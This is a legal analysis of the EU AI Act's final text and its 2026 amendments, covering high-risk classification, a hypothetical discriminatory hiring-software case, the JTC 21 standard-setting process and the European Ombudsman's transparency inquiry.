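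The final Act also extends self-assessment to whether a system is high-risk. Under the Draft Act, every system intended for a listed use was high-risk. Now a provider can conclude that such a system poses no significant risk because it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, detects patterns in earlier decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepares for a later assessment. The provider must document this conclusion and register the system, and an authority can overrule the conclusion. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. The exemption spares harmless software a heavy procedure, but the provider makes the first decision about whether its system qualifies, and saves money if it does.

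The final Act gives employers and other deployers clearer duties than the draft did. The draft mentioned the competence, training and authority of overseers only in a recital, but the final Act requires them. It does not restore the leaked version's protection for staff who overrule the system. The new fundamental rights impact assessment requires a deployer to consider, before first using a system, who might be harmed and what it will do if that happens. This applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance, so most private employers do not have to carry out an assessment.

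The 2024 Act also adds a requirement that authorities act independently, but its rules are less detailed than the GDPR's, which protect data protection authorities from outside instructions and guarantee them their own staff and budget.

In June 2023 Parliament voted to let people take an authority to court if it did not deal with their complaint, much as the GDPR does. After negotiations with the Council, the final Act left this right out. The authority must take a complaint into account in its market surveillance work and handle it under its own procedures, but the Act does not entitle the complainant to a decision. A recital gives a reason similar to the Commission's in 2021, that EU and national law already provide effective remedies.

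The exception for workers removes part of the "cliff edge" in national law, and member states may also pass stricter laws on the use of remote biometric identification. The definition of AI is also narrower, and a recital excludes software that only follows rules written by people, which leaves more software to national law. The Act contains no similar general permission for national laws in other areas, such as a law on lower-risk AI that landlords use to choose tenants. The opening recital still refers to preventing member states from restricting AI unless the Act explicitly authorises the restriction.

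This evidence is not enough to credit Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius with any of these changes. The data protection authorities had already pointed out that the draft Act left out the individuals affected by AI systems, the Aberdeen scholars had asked for a test based on effects, and Parliament had its own reasons for wanting complaint rights.

### A rejected job applicant

Suppose a private company uses software bought from a vendor to rank applicants and interviews only the top fifty. The software gives lower scores to applicants with gaps in their work history, and the company rejects a woman who took three years off to raise children.

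Under the Draft Act, a company providing software to rank job applicants would have checked its own product, and the employer would not have had to tell applicants about the ranking. An applicant who wanted to challenge the result would have had to rely on other laws.

The GDPR would entitle her to information about how her data is used. If the decision was fully automated, she could usually also ask for a person to review it. In 2023 the Court of Justice treated a credit score as an automated decision where lenders relied heavily on it, so a ranking that largely determines who gets an interview might also qualify. Under equality law, she could sue the employer for indirect discrimination. If she presented facts that suggest discrimination, the employer would have to prove there was none.

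Those facts are hard to obtain. In *Meister* (2012), a German company had twice rejected a software developer without an interview, and she suspected discrimination based on her sex, age and ethnic origin. The Court held that EU law gave her no right to learn whether the company had hired someone else, although a national court could take into account a refusal to disclose any information. Remedies already existed, as the Commission claimed, but a rejected applicant could struggle to use them.

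Under the final Act, the provider of hiring software still checks for itself whether the software complies. It cannot use the new exemption from the high-risk rules, because ranking applicants by their personal characteristics is profiling. The employer must assign oversight to someone with the necessary training and authority, and must tell applicants that it uses the system. The employer does not have to assess the effects on fundamental rights unless it provides public services.

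After the rejection, the applicant can ask the employer to explain the role of the software and the main elements of the decision. This right also applies to decisions that a manager makes with the software's help, which the GDPR's rules on automated decisions may not cover. If the explanation mentions the gap in her work history, she can use that in a discrimination claim. She would still need evidence that the software puts women at a disadvantage, and an explanation of one decision may not include other applicants' scores.

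A job applicant can also complain to the market surveillance authority. If it does nothing, the Act gives her no right to take it to court, though national law might. An equality body could obtain the provider's documentation and, if that was not enough, ask for a test of the software, as the draft also allowed. The new collective actions may not help her, because the directive behind them protects consumers and she may not count as one. A national law that protects workers better might help if it covers applicants.

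## How the standards were written, and the 2026 amendments

In 2021 Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius could only infer from other industries how private bodies would handle AI standards. CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee for the work, JTC 21, in June of that year. The Commission sent them its request for standards on 22 May 2023, more than a year before the final Act entered into force.

### The request and the missed deadline

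The Commission asked for standards that would help to minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, investigates complaints about EU institutions. She wrote in a September 2025 letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that this would require CEN and CENELEC to make "broader discretionary choices" about the design and use of high-risk systems, as well as technical choices.

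The first request was based on the Draft Act, so in 2025 the European Commission replaced it with one based on the final text. The standards are to cover the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. One JTC 21 working group is responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.

JTC 21 missed its original deadline of 30 April 2025. Two months before that date, about a dozen European Commission officials had reviewed all the drafts. In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission reported problems with the standards' level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

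JTC 21 could not simply adopt an international standard either. ISO/IEC 42001 sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems. The Commission considered using it as the Act's quality management standard but decided against it because the two texts use "risk" in different senses and their management systems have different aims. Such management standards mainly cover risks to an organisation's own objectives, while the Act covers risks to other people, so a company could manage the first kind well and still sell software that discriminates.

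In October 2025 the draft standard on quality management was the first to go out for public enquiry, the stage at which anyone may comment. The same month, CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures to speed up the rest. Small drafting groups would finish the most delayed texts, and a standard with enough support at the enquiry stage could skip the final vote of the national standards bodies. This saves months but leaves less room for groups that already struggle to take part.

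In February 2026, nearly three years after the first request, the Commission had not yet published the reference of any AI Act standard in the Official Journal, so no provider could rely on the presumption of conformity. The Commission said it was not planning common specifications at that stage but might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate.

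### Measuring bias and judging it

In *The European Approach to Regulating AI through Technical Standards* (2024), Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell of Télécom Paris doubt that a standard can determine what risk to a fundamental right is acceptable. Whether an interference with a right is justified depends on its purpose and circumstances, and that judgement belongs to courts and public authorities rather than to engineers.

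Suppose a program shortlists 200 of 1,000 male applicants (20 per cent) and 150 of 1,000 female applicants (15 per cent). Women are then shortlisted at three quarters of the rate of men. A standard can specify how to choose the test data and calculate this ratio, and two laboratories should get the same answer. But EU equality law sets no general ratio below which a hiring method becomes unlawful. The lawfulness of a gap depends on whether the employer can justify the criterion behind it, so a gap of this size may be lawful even where a smaller one is not.

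The Commission's checklist for reviewing standards makes this harder. It says a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, have reproducible and objectively verifiable tests, and avoid interpreting legal requirements. If JTC 21 set a maximum gap between men and women, it would come close to interpreting equality law, but letting each provider set the limit would leave room for arbitrary choices.

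A standard that covered only measurement would still be useful, because it would produce figures that regulators could compare across products and courts could use in discrimination cases. But employers might wrongly take compliance as proof that the software is fair. The presumption of conformity covers only the Act's requirements, so an employer could still lose a discrimination case over software that met every standard.

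### Who sits on JTC 21

In *Bias Baked In* (January 2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 members of the committee. Of these, 55 per cent worked for companies or consultancies and 9 per cent represented civil society. CEN and CENELEC do not publish the experts' employers, so the group had to establish these affiliations itself.

The Commission replied that JTC 21 had more than 200 experts and that a majority from industry was functional, given the work involved. If there were 200 experts, the count missed 57 of them, and the true share from companies and consultancies could be anywhere from about 39 to 68 per cent.

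A year later the Commission gave the Ombudsman a different account, citing a questionnaire that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness had sent to members in March 2025. In the results, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. The two counts may conflict less than they seem to, because a self-employed consultant could be counted as an "independent" in one and as part of industry in the other. Outsiders cannot easily check this, since the results are on a platform that requires a login. The Commission also said it held no official statistics on the matter.

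It defended industry's role on the grounds that turning legal requirements into specifications takes technical expertise and that companies are the main users of those specifications. Both points are true and are reasons to include companies, but they do not show that companies should outnumber the people whose rights are at stake.

Those people have more of a voice than readers of the 2021 article would expect. EU law recognises four organisations that represent small firms, consumers, environmental interests and workers in standardisation, and all four follow JTC 21's work. Small Business Standards leads the working group on risk and quality management. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads the inclusiveness task group, and the consumer body ANEC has experts in every working group. Equinet, the network of national equality bodies, also takes part.

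Their resources are small. The EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and ETUC €366,000 to cover standards of every kind, from toys to AI. The Commission acknowledged that long procedures, the cost of attending and a lack of specialist skills still hold them back. They are also bound by the committee's confidentiality rules. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which is meant to open up the process, refers readers who want details of a draft to their national standards body.

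### The courts on standards as law

Since 2021 the Court of Justice has twice considered rules that the public cannot freely read. *Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd* (2022) concerned an EU law that requires manufacturers to measure the tar and nicotine from cigarettes by methods set out in ISO standards, which the Official Journal does not print. A Dutch anti-smoking foundation objected that these methods understate what smokers inhale, because smokers' fingers and lips cover tiny holes in the filter that stay open in the testing machine.

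The Court held that EU law may refer to such standards, but they cannot bind the general public unless the Official Journal publishes them. They can bind manufacturers, who have access to them through the standards bodies. The foundation had also complained that the tobacco industry helped to write the standards, but the Court held that this alone did not make the EU's rule invalid. The case depended on a treaty about tobacco control, but it suggests that a challenge to AI standards is unlikely to succeed merely because technology companies helped to draft them.

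The Court of Justice went further on access to standards in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024). Two non-profit groups had asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three of them on toys. The Commission denied the request to protect the standards bodies' copyright, and the EU's lower court upheld the refusal in 2021. The Court of Justice overturned both decisions because an overriding public interest justified disclosure (Euronews, 2024). It reasoned that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that people must be able to read the law. It did not decide whether copyright can protect standards.

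Under the ruling, someone affected by hiring software who files a request no longer has to pay the fee of a few hundred euros that Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius complained about. The ruling does not make private standard-setting unlawful. If anything, it strengthens the case that CEN and CENELEC exercise public power, which was the premise of the 2021 argument about delegation.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

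Corporate Europe Observatory tried to extend this reasoning from finished standards to the drafting process. In May 2025 it asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of one JTC 21 working group. In July it complained to the Ombudsman. It wanted the Commission to publish affiliations, minutes and working documents, make consultants name their clients, and ensure a better balance of interests.

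Anjinho opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. The Commission had told the campaigners that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how they produce it. Anjinho found this hard to reconcile with *James Elliott*, in which the Court had relied on the Commission's detailed monitoring of the standards bodies' work.

In its reply of 12 February 2026, the Commission accepted a "central role" before, during and after the drafting. Seven of its officials attend JTC 21 as observers, where they explain the Act and point out problems early but do not vote or write the text. The Commission will review the finished standards with its own staff, whereas in other fields it has often relied on outside consultants. This partly answers Schepel's doubt that the Commission had the technical resources to defend its decisions on standards.

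The Commission conceded less on transparency. It argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal publishes its reference, so *Public.Resource.Org* does not cover drafts or minutes. It also argued that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. The argument about legal effect is reasonable, but it means the public gains a right to see the rules only after the committee has made its choices.

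The Commission also rejected copying the rules that apply to its own expert groups. Those experts must declare that they have no conflict of interest, a requirement that would exclude companies that make AI. This is a good reason not to copy the rules in full, but a weaker one for keeping affiliations secret, since an expert can name an employer and stay on the committee.

In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Anjinho noted that the Court had left open whether the public interest might also require disclosure of drafting documents. The Ombudsman asked for a meeting about what the Commission could legally demand of the standards bodies.

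Anjinho found no maladministration in the decision of 25 November 2026, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). Anjinho concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account and that its review of their work was "meaningful" and substantive, but still made several suggestions and encouraged the Commission to use its existing means to make the bodies more open. The Ombudsman's announcement two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), put that request in its headline. The Ombudsman cannot enforce suggestions, so the campaigners won support for more openness but no right to the minutes.

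### What the 2026 amendments changed

Because the standards were not ready, the EU postponed the main duties for listed high-risk systems, such as hiring software, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament approved the postponement in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the amendments entered into force on 27 July.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moves the start of the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Legislators gave late standards as a main reason, along with the lack of common specifications and guidance and delays in setting up national authorities. The Commission had first proposed that the duties start once enough support for compliance was available, and by these dates at the latest. The adopted text fixes the dates, so the duties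 will begin even if the standards are late again.

Providers of hiring software could legally have complied without using the standards, but legislators concluded that applying the duties without standards and other support would cost too much. This conclusion strongly supports the 2021 prediction that companies would depend on standards in practice.

The delay will also matter after the duties begin, because a system already on the market by then can generally stay on sale without meeting them until its design changes significantly. This depends on when the first unit went on the market, not when each later unit is sold. A vendor that launches a hiring program in November 2027 could therefore go on selling the same version to private employers for years.

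Trade unions and civil society groups had condemned the Commission's wider package of digital reforms in November 2025 as a rollback of fundamental rights. The delay gives employers 16 more months before they must assign trained overseers to hiring software and tell applicants that they use it. Applicants may also have to wait for the right to an explanation, because it applies only to high-risk systems and the rules for classifying them are among those postponed.

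The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo had made the opposite complaint, that the Draft Act's high-risk rules demanded too much. The postponement does not settle that dispute, since most requirements for hiring software will be the same in 2027 as they would have been in 2026. Providers get more time, and small and medium-sized ones get simpler paperwork.

Machinery makers face a larger change, because the Act's high-risk requirements will no longer apply to them directly. Instead, the Commission must write matching requirements into the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until that law has its own AI standards, manufacturers may use those written for the Act. The Commission must also identify, by August 2027, where other product laws already give equivalent protection, so that companies do not have to do the same work twice. This return to the kind of law that product safety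 experts know is sensible for a robot arm that might crush a hand, but it does nothing for software whose main risk is discrimination.

The Commission had wanted to drop the duty to register a listed system when its provider decides that it is not high-risk. Legislators kept the duty, citing public accountability, but reduced the information providers must give about each system. Journalists and regulators will still be able to see which companies have used the exemption.

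The amendments widen the exemption for using sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. Until now it covered only providers of high-risk systems. It now also covers deployers of those systems, and providers and deployers of other AI, if the processing is strictly necessary and no other data would work. They must secure the data, delete them afterwards and record why they needed them. An employer could check whether a program it has bought disadvantages a minority among its own applicants, which the vendor's tests might miss. But the employer has no duty to check, and a ban on access by other parties could make it hard to share the data with the vendor or an outside auditor.

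Equality bodies must now go through the market surveillance authority when they use their powers under the Act to obtain a provider's documentation. The authority has to answer without undue delay. Equality bodies keep any power under other laws to ask the provider directly.

### The proposal for a new standardisation law

The amendments also require the Commission to ask the standards bodies for further standards that help companies comply with the Act and other product laws together. On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the 2012 regulation that governs the whole standards system. It wants to cut the average time for producing a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026).

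Under the proposal, the Commission would set clearer deadlines and could make wider use of specifications written outside the official bodies. Other standards organisations could contribute, and companies could use interim results to help show that they comply. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, Adach (2026) welcomed the proposal on behalf of OpenForum Europe, which promotes open technology.

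On participation, the Commission emphasised access for smaller firms, which are often absent from standards committees but have different interests from job applicants or welfare claimants. If more organisations wrote specifications, ETUC and ANEC would also have more committees to follow on the same budgets.

Parliament and the Council could use the proposal to make standard-setting more transparent. The current regulation requires the standards bodies to publish a work programme and report each year on who takes part, but the Commission did not point the Ombudsman to any rule requiring them to name the experts' employers. Legislators could add one and also require committees to publish their minutes.

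The Commission also wants to clarify when it may adopt common specifications if standards are not ready. Under the AI Act, it must first wait for a request for standards to fail, and the 2023 request shows how long that can take. An easier route would let a public institution write the rules on bias if JTC 21 does not finish in time. This alone would not give the people affected a say, because the Commission would draft the specifications and a committee of national representatives would vote on them.
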